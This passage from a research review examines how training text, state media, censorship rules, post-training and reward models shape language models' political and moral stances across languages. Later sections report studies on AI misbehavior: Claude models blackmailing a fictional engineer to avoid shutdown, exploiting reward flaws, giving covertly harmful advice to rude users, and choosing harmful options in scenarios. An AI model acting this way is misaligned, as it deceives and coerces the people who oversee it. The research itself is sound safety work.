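Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies, taken alone, could have a more benign explanation. People writing in Chinese might be kinder to China than people writing in English even if the state never intervened. The Llama experiment partly supports this, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model's answers more favorable. But scripted news had a stronger effect than unscripted news on the same topics, which a general difference between the languages can't explain. And the ordinary pages come from a censored web, so they don't show what people would write if they were free to criticize.

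The pattern seems to concern a country's own government, rather than models sounding more positive in some languages. It disappeared when the researchers asked about China and the United States in the languages of the 37 countries. The original pattern held when they used Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the language of comparison, except for one model with Chinese.

The result for the 37 countries is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also differ from the others in wealth, national pride or how much their people write online. Nor can the correlation separate the effect of official text that a state adds from the effect of criticism that it prevents. Competition among free news outlets may encourage negative stories, which would explain the slightly critical answers in the freest countries. The researchers argue that influence through the media best explains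 all six results together, but they say in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models.

Companies had essentially retired the models in the work by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the main tests on newer ones. Their *Model Audit* compares answers in Chinese and English from nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave answers more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The *Cross-National Audit* again finds that answers in the local language are more favorable where the press is less free.

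In the new tests, the researchers changed the method by having a panel of six models judge most of the answers and by leaving out questions that a model had refused in either language. The exclusion matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused about a third of the questions in the cross-national test, compared with 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also show a weakness in comparing a model's answers across languages. Its answers about China differed only slightly between Chinese and English because the English answers were already strongly favorable. A small gap can mean that a model is critical in both languages or that it repeats the official position in both.

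### State media in other languages

China has a huge internet, so official text there is mixed with a lot of other writing. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much web data comes from state media of all kinds, including both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets under government control. They searched FineWeb, a large filtered version of Common Crawl, for pages from outlets listed in a state media database, and collected 118 million articles in 114 languages.

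| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The figures for Russian and Chinese are only 1.0 and 0.2 percent. The Chinese figure doesn't contradict the 1.64 percent in CulturaX, because Li, Haider and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while the earlier study looked for official wording anywhere. The true share of official wording in Uyghur or Belarusian could likewise be higher than the figure in the table.

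When a language has little text online, one or two governments can supply a considerable part of a model's training text in that language. This text isn't always propaganda, since the state media pages in Māori and Nynorsk all come from independent broadcasters. Either way, professional news reduces the share of the training text that is everyday conversation.

State media supplied only a small share of English pages, 0.36 percent in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. But the share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 percent. Controlled outlets more than doubled their page count around 2016. Then, in 2024, many independent publishers began blocking the programs that collect web pages, and the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold.

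Part of this rise depends on the researchers' use of 2025 labels to classify the outlets in every year. With 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent. Publishers who block crawlers to protect their work may therefore leave controlled outlets with a larger share of the news that models learn from.

State media can also affect answers without any training. In another experiment, Li, Haider and colleagues let models look up articles before answering questions about disputed territories. When a model retrieved one country's state media, its answers shifted toward that country's claims. English-language articles written for foreign readers had the strongest effect.

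### Political figures and refused questions

Models' answers also differ between languages on subjects other than a country's own government. Buyl and colleagues had models rate their own descriptions of political figures, then grouped the figures by political position. The largest dimension of variation in the ratings, which accounted for 55 percent of it, ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell toward the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian fell toward the conservative end.

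Compared with the average across languages, models' answers in Chinese were more negative about China's critics, and their answers in Russian were more critical of the West. Their answers in Arabic were more favorable to advocates of free markets, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between Western and non-Western values.

The developer's region also mattered. The two models at the nationalist extreme, Jais and Silma, came from companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Teuken, whose German developers wanted it to reflect European values, was an outlier at the progressive end in French and Spanish. But region and language are hard to separate here, as with XiaoIce in China.

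In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four models from China and five from the United States the same 145 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. They asked each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the models from China refused 10 to 60 percent of the time, while the American models refused at most 2.8 percent of the time.

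Models were more likely to refuse in Chinese than in English. Censored training text could explain this, since decades of censorship have left little Chinese text about some events, including protests. But refusal rates differed much less between the two languages than between models from China and models from other countries. The models from China also refused much less often on less sensitive topics, which suggests that their developers had restricted particular subjects.

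Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a government security assessment. Pan and Xu consider these rules a likely cause of the refusals, though their study doesn't prove it. Some answers were also inaccurate. One model from China described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A state can therefore affect a model through the text in its language and through rules for developers. On the gatekeeper view, both are ways of deciding what a model may learn or output.

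### Moral judgments in different languages

Governments rarely tell people what to think about personal matters such as paternity tests, so everyday dilemmas are a better guide to ordinary norms. Li, Kang and De Bie used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese test of moral judgment. They translated each set into the other language. For nine models, they also varied the language of the written reasoning, so a model might read a story in English and reason about it in Chinese.

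On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language a model reasoned in shifted the share of people it blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The Chinese dilemmas gave almost the same result. Most models were more lenient when they both read and reasoned in Chinese.

Changing the language of the story reversed about as many individual verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas as changing the language of the reasoning did. Many of the reversals from changing the story's language must have cancelled out, while reasoning in Chinese moved verdicts more consistently in one direction. A developer who looked only at averages would miss many of the people who got a different verdict because of their language.

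Language changed the models' severity more than their priorities. Li, Kang and De Bie estimated how strongly considerations such as care, equality and loyalty affected each model's verdicts. These considerations ranked similarly across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order. In some individual cases, though, a model's reasons could shift from equality in English to loyalty in Chinese.

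Part of the effect may be role-play, because the instructions told models to think like "a native Chinese speaker". When the researchers asked for Chinese answers based on English moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. The reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts, so the difference in length may also contribute to the effect.

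When a model gives a different verdict in Chinese, that verdict may be no closer to what Chinese speakers think. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models in six languages, using some dilemmas that people had judged in their own language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 against English speakers' judgments, 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. On a set of Chinese dilemmas with Chinese judgments, models matched the judgments slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese.

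Low scores may partly reflect poor command of a language, since a model that misreads a Hindi story will also misjudge it. But Farid and colleagues found that the models' reasoning was more alike across languages than their verdicts. The one model whose explanations they analyzed in depth most often weighed consequences in every language except Hindi, where it most often appealed to duty. The moral values that people in each community expressed only occasionally predicted the models' choices, and did not predict them at all in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

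The researchers then traced phrases in the answers of OLMo-2, an open model trained mainly on English, to documents in its training data. For answers in Chinese, 89 percent of the traceable web pages were in Chinese, and for answers in Spanish, 85 percent were in Spanish. A model can therefore draw its wording from local text without adopting local values. But only about 3 percent of the words in its English answers matched training text exactly, so the researchers could learn little from this method about where the rest of an answer came from.

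Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, using 86,400 dilemmas in six languages. Each dilemma offered one action that fits official and traditional Chinese values and another that conflicts with them. Models often chose differently when the same dilemma was presented in another language, but how their choices changed depended on the model.

### English norms in other languages

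Some evidence suggests that a model's norms vary much less between languages than the norms of the people who speak them. According to *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, political opinions that a model acquires through further training in English also appear in its answers in other Western languages. The model may rely on English when it answers in the other languages, or the languages may be so closely linked inside the model that training in any of them would change its answers in the rest. Researchers could test which explanation is right by repeating the training in a different language.

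*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) argues that American values persist even in models from China. It also cites earlier results in which some models gave more weight to purity in English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. This is the opposite of what was expected, because low concern for purity is supposed to be typical of Western values. Newer and larger models answer dilemmas more consistently across languages, which could mean that they apply Western norms in every language.

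It isn't certain that English training text is what makes models' answers Western. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project all resemble Western populations on a standard survey of values. One of them, AceGPT, had extra training for Arabic, but its answers were no closer to Arab values. However, the survey's ten questions were in English, so the results don't show how the models would answer in Arabic or Chinese.

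The results on politics and morality may be compatible. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on a model when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. Official news about a national leader often meets these conditions, but advice about a difficult relative doesn't, because people word it in many different ways and a great deal of it is in English. A model could therefore repeat a government's view of itself in the local language while its answers about family quarrels still resemble those of English-speaking internet users.

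### A developer's filter for Russian

Developers can remove state media from the training data. Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They argue that Russian state-controlled media fill the public web with falsehoods, which then reach language models.

They first filtered out websites on ban lists, including sites restricted in the European Union for spreading propaganda or disinformation. The remaining Russian text still included material with strong anti-Western and pro-Russian sentiment and propaganda against Ukraine. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and removed the groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

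Most of the matches in the Chinese study were wording that other sites had copied, which blocking particular sites would have missed. But a topic filter removes pages by subject, regardless of who wrote them. Exiled journalists, many Ukrainians, and gay people describing their own lives also write in Russian, and the filter could remove their pages too. English blocklists removed harmless pages about same-sex marriage, and a topic filter may likewise delete the replies to a hostile norm along with the pages that express it.

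The remaining Russian text should contain less propaganda, but probably also less argument about the war from any side. The model's Russian answers about the war may rely more on what it learned from Ukrainian, Polish, Latvian or English text. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the base model on grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, so their results don't show whether its political answers in Russian changed.

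## How closely models follow their data, and what later training changes

Removing one side of an argument from a training corpus will change a model's opinions only if those opinions come from the text. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing existing models with their training data and by training models on different text, though post-training can complicate both kinds of test.

### Political text and political answers

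Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared three families of open models, Pythia, Falcon2 and Olmo 3, whose corpora don't overlap. In the 2026 revision, they sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each corpus, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

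| Training text | Model | Documents that lean left or right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 base | 6.0% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 base | 4.9% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon2 | 4.5% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 6.2% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
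| Example answers (post-training) | Olmo 3 after this stage | 2.6% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs (post-training) | Olmo 3 after this stage | 2.3% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Post-training text was political less than half as often as pretraining text, but it was much more lopsided when it was.

These ratios are approximate. In a test on news articles, the classifier correctly labeled 59 percent of the left-leaning ones and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. It also labeled 14 percent of neutral articles as partisan. Even a much lower error rate would add many neutral documents to the partisan counts in a corpus where about 95 percent of documents are neutral. But when the researchers counted news articles by the known politics of their publishers instead of the classifier's labels, they again found more left-leaning text in the three corpora they could check.

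A left-leaning document may say nothing about a particular policy, so the researchers also measured support for eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. For each corpus and policy, they calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. A corpus with 300 documents in favor and 100 against scores 0.5. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week.

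The policy stances in the corpora and the models mostly matched. Both showed support for environmental protection and a larger welfare state, for instance, and little stance on law and order. The average correlation between their stances was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Each correlation behind that figure is very uncertain because it rests on only eight policies. For Falcon2, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, it runs from −0.09 to 0.93, which includes zero, meaning no relationship. The average covers seven pairings of a model with a body of text, and five of them involve versions of Olmo 3.

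The stances in the pretraining corpora also correlate with each other, at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.9 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the other corpus at at least 0.74. We therefore can't tell from a high correlation which text a model learned its opinions from.

The correlation also cannot show whether a model exaggerates the majority opinion in its data. Suppose 60 percent of the documents on each policy take one side, and the model takes that side every time. The correlation would be perfect, even though the model had turned a modest majority into unanimity. The result is therefore as consistent with a model that amplifies the most common opinion as with one that reproduces its corpus.

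Finally, nobody changed the training text to see whether the model changed with it, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) offers two possible reasons why models lean left. The news, academic and social media text in their corpora may lean liberal, and it may also reflect expert consensus, which agrees with progressive positions on various issues. These explanations are hard to separate. A model might favor environmental protection because it has learned what climate scientists say, and not because environmentalists write more comments than their opponents. Ceron and colleagues counted all kinds of documents together, so their results don't show how much forum conversation contributed.

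### Court cases and partisan posts

A model could match its corpus just because the corpus matches the public. To separate agreement with the corpus from agreement with the public, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) used a survey on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. At least 1,500 people answered each question. For example, 77 percent of Republicans but 29 percent of Democrats agreed with the Court's ruling that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic.

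The researchers asked eight post-trained models the same questions, 30 times each with varied wording. They then searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. The models' answers closely matched the views in the corpora but did not correlate strongly with the opinions of the people surveyed. The real corpora thus showed the same difference between the average comment and the average person as the invented town.

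However, only the two Olmo models had definitely trained on the corpus the researchers compared them with. For most of the others, the corpora only approximated the training data, and some developers had published nothing about that data. Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, was also one of the eight models tested, so any slant in how it reads court cases could affect both its ratings and its own answers.

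Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' answers and their post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 for Olmo 3's example answers. The difference may be due to the topics studied, since a collection of example answers probably contains plenty of text relevant to welfare or the environment but very little about any one court case.

In a more direct test in 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues further trained small existing models on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved toward the politics of the new text, but not very far. Like the later experiment that trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media, this test shows that partisan text can change a model's answers, but not how much such text contributed to the original model's politics.

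### How opinion tests can mislead

Most of these results depend on asking a model for its opinion. Researchers usually give the model a statement and ask whether it agrees, or give it two options and ask it to pick one. They then read its answer or compare the probabilities it assigns to the permitted answers.

The form of a question can affect the result as much as its subject. Suppose a model agrees with 80 percent of statements, regardless of their content. It will appear to firmly support free childcare, with a stance of 0.6, when asked whether childcare should be free, and to firmly oppose it when asked whether parents should pay for all childcare themselves. A researcher who asks both questions equally often will get an average of zero, which is correct because the model has no stance on childcare. Models may also tend to choose the first option, or change their answer when the researcher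 rephrases an instruction.

To test whether a model's stance is stable, Ceron and colleagues used six wordings of each statement, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, and combined them with twelve sets of instructions. They collected 30 answers to each of the 72 versions, or 2,160 answers per statement. The test still doesn't resemble an ordinary conversation.

Forcing a choice can also produce a preference that users would almost never see. If a model would decline to answer 97 percent of the time, choose the first option 2 percent of the time and the second 1 percent, comparing only the two options shows a two-to-one preference. Researchers can instead let the model write freely and have another model classify the answer, but the result then depends on how well the classifier recognizes a stance.

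Base models are especially hard to test because they may continue the questionnaire instead of answering it. A stance that seems to appear during post-training could therefore have been there earlier, before the model learned to answer questions.

### What reward models inherit

Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a program that scores answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person, or sometimes another model, has marked the better one. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that score well. Since the scores are supposed to represent people's preferences, two reward models that learn from the same comparisons should give high scores to the same things.

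Developers build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, and the reward model keeps some of that model's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. They asked questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier test, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

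The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. Psychologists call these two groups of values agency and communion. The difference was moderate, and both kinds of model had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

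The researchers found the same split in the probabilities of pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any post-training. They then trained their own reward models from the two families on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to bring the two families close together, and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. In a pair of reward models from other developers, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

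A base model can influence the finished assistant in two ways, as the formula for the ideal result of this kind of training shows:

new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

Here x is the user's message, y is a possible answer, r is the reward model's score, and β sets how much the scores count. The formula has the same form as the one for choosing among personas, with the reward in place of the evidence. Suppose a model is four times as likely to recommend staying close to family as moving away for a better job. With β set to 1, the recommendation to move must score about 1.4 points higher for the two to be equally likely. A smaller advantage weakens the old preference without reversing it. If the developer builds the reward model from the same base model, the scores may also favor staying close to family.

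These results show that preferences from pretraining can persist, but not that the models learned them from conversation. Christian and colleagues trace the difference back to the pretrained models, but not to specific training data. Meta and Google may have used different sources, languages or filters, and nobody outside the companies can compare their training text. One-word answers are also a narrow measure, and a model that scores "Freedom" highly may not give more individualistic advice.

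### How values change between training stages

Researchers can study post-training more closely in Olmo 3 because its developers published a version of the model from every stage. In 2026, researchers tested these versions on 43,960 questions that each implicitly set one value against another. A language model judged which value each answer favored. The researchers used these judgments to rank 265 values, much as chess ratings rank players from the results of their games.

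The ranking of values changed most when the model learned from example answers to ordinary requests and when it learned from preference pairs. The example answers moved values related to safety up the ranking, and the preference pairs moved them down again. The ranking changed less when the model learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning. It changed least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because Olmo's rewards in that stage covered only tasks with checkable answers.

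Many of these changes may come from a difference in how often the model refuses requests. Some values, such as respect for intellectual property, usually appear in this test as refusals, so a model that refuses more often will score higher on many values at once, even if it gives each one the same weight as before. The researchers also wrote a second set of questions that were unlikely to lead to refusals. On those, the safety-related values still tended to move together, though less strongly.

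In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) got a partly different result when they trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the free-form answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Stances changed early in training on example answers, and how they changed depended on the examples. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the share of neutral answers hardly increased, but the share of supportive ones rose by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat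 produced neutrality because GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers, often avoided taking sides. If so, OpenAI's decision about how its chatbot should behave affected another company's model, because that model was trained on people's conversations with the chatbot.

Preference training usually changed the models' stances less. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so a model learns little about which position to take on immigration if both answers take the same one. In the standard dataset, the two answers usually expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built a dataset in which the answers expressed different values, preference training did change the models' stances, by an amount that depended on the training method.

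This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Olmo 3. Preference training can change values greatly if the preferred answers consistently express different values from the rejected ones. Olmo's preference pairs seem to have favored complying with requests, though perhaps nobody intended them to teach anything about safety.

Christian and colleagues found that a difference between two families of models persisted, which is also compatible with large changes during post-training. Suppose one model scores 70 for communion and another scores 50, and the same training lowers both by 30 points. Each model has changed considerably, but the difference between them is still 20 points. The Olmo study followed a single model, so it couldn't detect such a difference.

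Olmo's political stances need another explanation, since Ceron and colleagues found that they leaned the same way at every stage of training. Its post-training text leaned left more strongly than its pretraining text, so later training was unlikely to reverse them. Testing whether stances learned in pretraining resist later training would require post-training text that leans the other way.

Some of what a model learns in pretraining remains after later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits appear very early in pretraining. Researchers can use directions from an early base model to steer the finished assistant, although each stage of post-training changes how the traits show up in its answers. The later stages therefore seem to reuse traits the model has already learned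 to represent, but this doesn't determine how strongly the assistant will express them.

### Changing the text before post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave the same post-training to four 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models had learned from versions of a corpus of about 550 billion tokens that differed in their text about AI systems. Web text contains many stories and arguments about machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model writing as an AI assistant might use them as a guide.

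One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful option in a series of two-choice scenarios. The synthetic documents were based on some of these scenarios but not others.

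| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios behind the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even in scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The effect also lasted through post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished assistant trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained with the good examples.

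More surprisingly, the model pretrained on the bad examples became less harmful after post-training than the model that had learned from ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a behavior early on may make that behavior easier to suppress in later training, as in the experiments that added 4chan text. The pretraining text still had a lasting effect on the assistant's behavior, but in the opposite direction from the examples.

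This experiment is stronger causal evidence than any correlation between training data and models' answers. However, the models only had to choose between two written options, and most of the safety examples in their post-training concerned dangerous requests from users, which is a different problem. More relevant post-training might have closed the gap. Each pretraining run was also too expensive to repeat.

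### Whether timing matters

Tice and colleagues found that showing a base model the good examples only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the assistants chose the harmful option 15.2 percent of the time when the examples came only at the end, compared with 13.2 percent when they appeared throughout.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a larger difference. They inserted first-person comments into about 10 percent of the documents in a corpus, written as though an assistant with a particular set of principles were reacting to the text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about half a percent to the corpus. They trained some models on the comments from the beginning of pretraining and others only in its last stage. All then had the same post-training.

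In the larger experiment, with models of 3 billion parameters, assistants exposed to the comments early ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Assistants that saw the comments only at the end, or never, ranked learning and creativity highest. Early exposure also reduced risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining. Late exposure was enough, though, to help assistants resist attempts to bypass safety training.

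The two experiments taught models different things. Tice and colleagues showed models examples of AI systems facing many of the situations in the test, which a model might learn quickly. Minder and colleagues wanted models to apply general principles to unfamiliar dilemmas, which may require practice in many contexts. Scale may also matter, because early exposure did not change the ranking of values in a smaller experiment with models of 1.7 billion parameters.

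Early exposure to the comments improved results on the moral dilemmas only when the post-training answers expressed the same character. With ordinary answers to the same requests, most of this advantage disappeared. The persona selection account would predict this, since post-training had not selected that character.

In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that mentioned a particular principle. Models with early exposure still cited the principle about a fifth as often as they would have with the examples. A model with ordinary pretraining never cited it, as expected, since nothing in its training had introduced the principle.

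Experiments by Minder and colleagues show that the same post-training can produce different values in different base models, which contradicts a strict version of the later-training view. But their conclusion that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining is too strong, because their post-training consisted of 300,000 single-turn conversations and included no reinforcement learning, which large developers now use heavily.

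### When later training erases a value

Values that a model learns from documents don't always last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate toward animals, a subject that ordinary safety training rarely covers. They trained one copy on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that treated animal welfare as part of sound decision-making, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

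The copy trained on documents scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for the other copy. The researchers then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 48 and 42 percent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, and the difference was no longer significant.

The comparison favored the documents from the start because they supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The later scores are also hard to interpret, because the copy trained on questions and answers improved by about ten points during training unrelated to animals. The test therefore probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

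Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because of the order of training. They added the documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used far less text, about 5 million tokens of documents compared with 5.5 billion. A value that appears throughout pretraining may be harder to displace than one added in a brief extra stage.

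Further training on 60,000 examples from an unrelated subject, chemistry education, also made all of Minder and colleagues' models follow their principles less well, though those with early exposure remained ahead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what they had lost. A developer can therefore preserve a value by continuing to train on it, but has to know that the value is at risk.

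### Evidence from a commercial assistant

Most of these models are far smaller than the assistants people use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on Claude models at Anthropic, prompted by a test in which models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that post-training had not caused this behavior. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave. They think it probably learned this largely from science fiction.

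As evidence, Anthropic reports that Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if it were no longer playing the character it had learned in post-training. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But Anthropic did not pretrain a version of Claude without science fiction, so its account of where the behavior came from is still an inference. In earlier preliminary work at the company, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents discussing Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its reward could make this behavior more or less common, even without demonstrations of it.

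Training on conversations could also reduce a model's harmful behavior, depending on what the conversations contained. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like those in the test. The rate of harmful behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

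This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that post-training affects only surface wording, because advice to users carried over to situations where the model itself had to act. Pretraining could still be important, since the model may have applied the advice so broadly because pretraining had already taught it what kind of person gives such advice.

### Human characters that an assistant resembles

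Text about AI systems is a small part of what people write, so it matters whether an assistant also picks up values from text about people. *Story Imprinting* tested this by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude, and the helper responds by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

After training on stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none in which the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave such advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users. The assistant had learned a norm for treating rude people from fewer than 2 percent of the stories, none of which mentioned an AI. An average of the stories would hardly have included this behavior, so the result supports the repertoire view's claim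 that context can bring out rare behavior.

In another experiment, the stories described helpers who gave good advice about spreadsheets but whose body language suggested they disliked the work. An assistant trained on them became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, although no character had said anything against spreadsheets. A filter for objectionable statements would not remove such text.

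Besides favoring helpful characters, the assistant adopted more from characters with ties to universities such as Yale and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model represents the assistant as similar to people from elite universities. If ordinary pretraining works the same way, a forum member's influence would depend partly on how closely that person resembles a polite, educated helper, and angry commenters might affect an assistant less than their share of the text suggests. So far the evidence comes only from short synthetic stories that the models learned after pretraining, in some cases after they had already become assistants.

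## Whether the average would be a good standard

After post-training, no deployed model is likely to express exactly the average norms of online conversation. If one did, its developer would still have to decide whether that was a good result.

### The safety of ordinary behavior

The main argument for imitating people is that everyone knows roughly how badly people behave. A system that pursues a goal in its own way might do something nobody has prepared for. Cohen and Hutter apply this argument to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A system that took total control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from the people it imitates.

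Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an advanced imitator could still be dangerous. One is that predicting people well requires a system to decide what to think about, so some part of it will pursue accurate prediction as a goal and seize resources to achieve it. They reply that this part would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. All its past actions would have taken place inside a computation that ends when the prediction is made, and the simplest model of its actions would not extend beyond that computation.

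This defense covers only the most extreme harms, such as human extinction. A chatbot that imitates a commenter who mocks newcomers could still make many people miserable.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Developers usually want a system that does better than the average person. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a compromise between imitation and optimization called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of actions, such as all the replies people might write to a message, each weighted by how likely a person is to write it. It ranks the replies by a score for usefulness, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original probabilities. When q is 1, the quantilizer only imitates. As q approaches zero, it becomes an optimizer that always gives the highest-scoring reply.

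The score may leave out something important, so Taylor asks how much harm the system could do if it does. Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining reply 1/q times as likely as before and rules out all the others. If D(y) is the probability that a person gives reply y, and Q(y) is the probability that the quantilizer does, then

Q(y) ≤ D(y) / q

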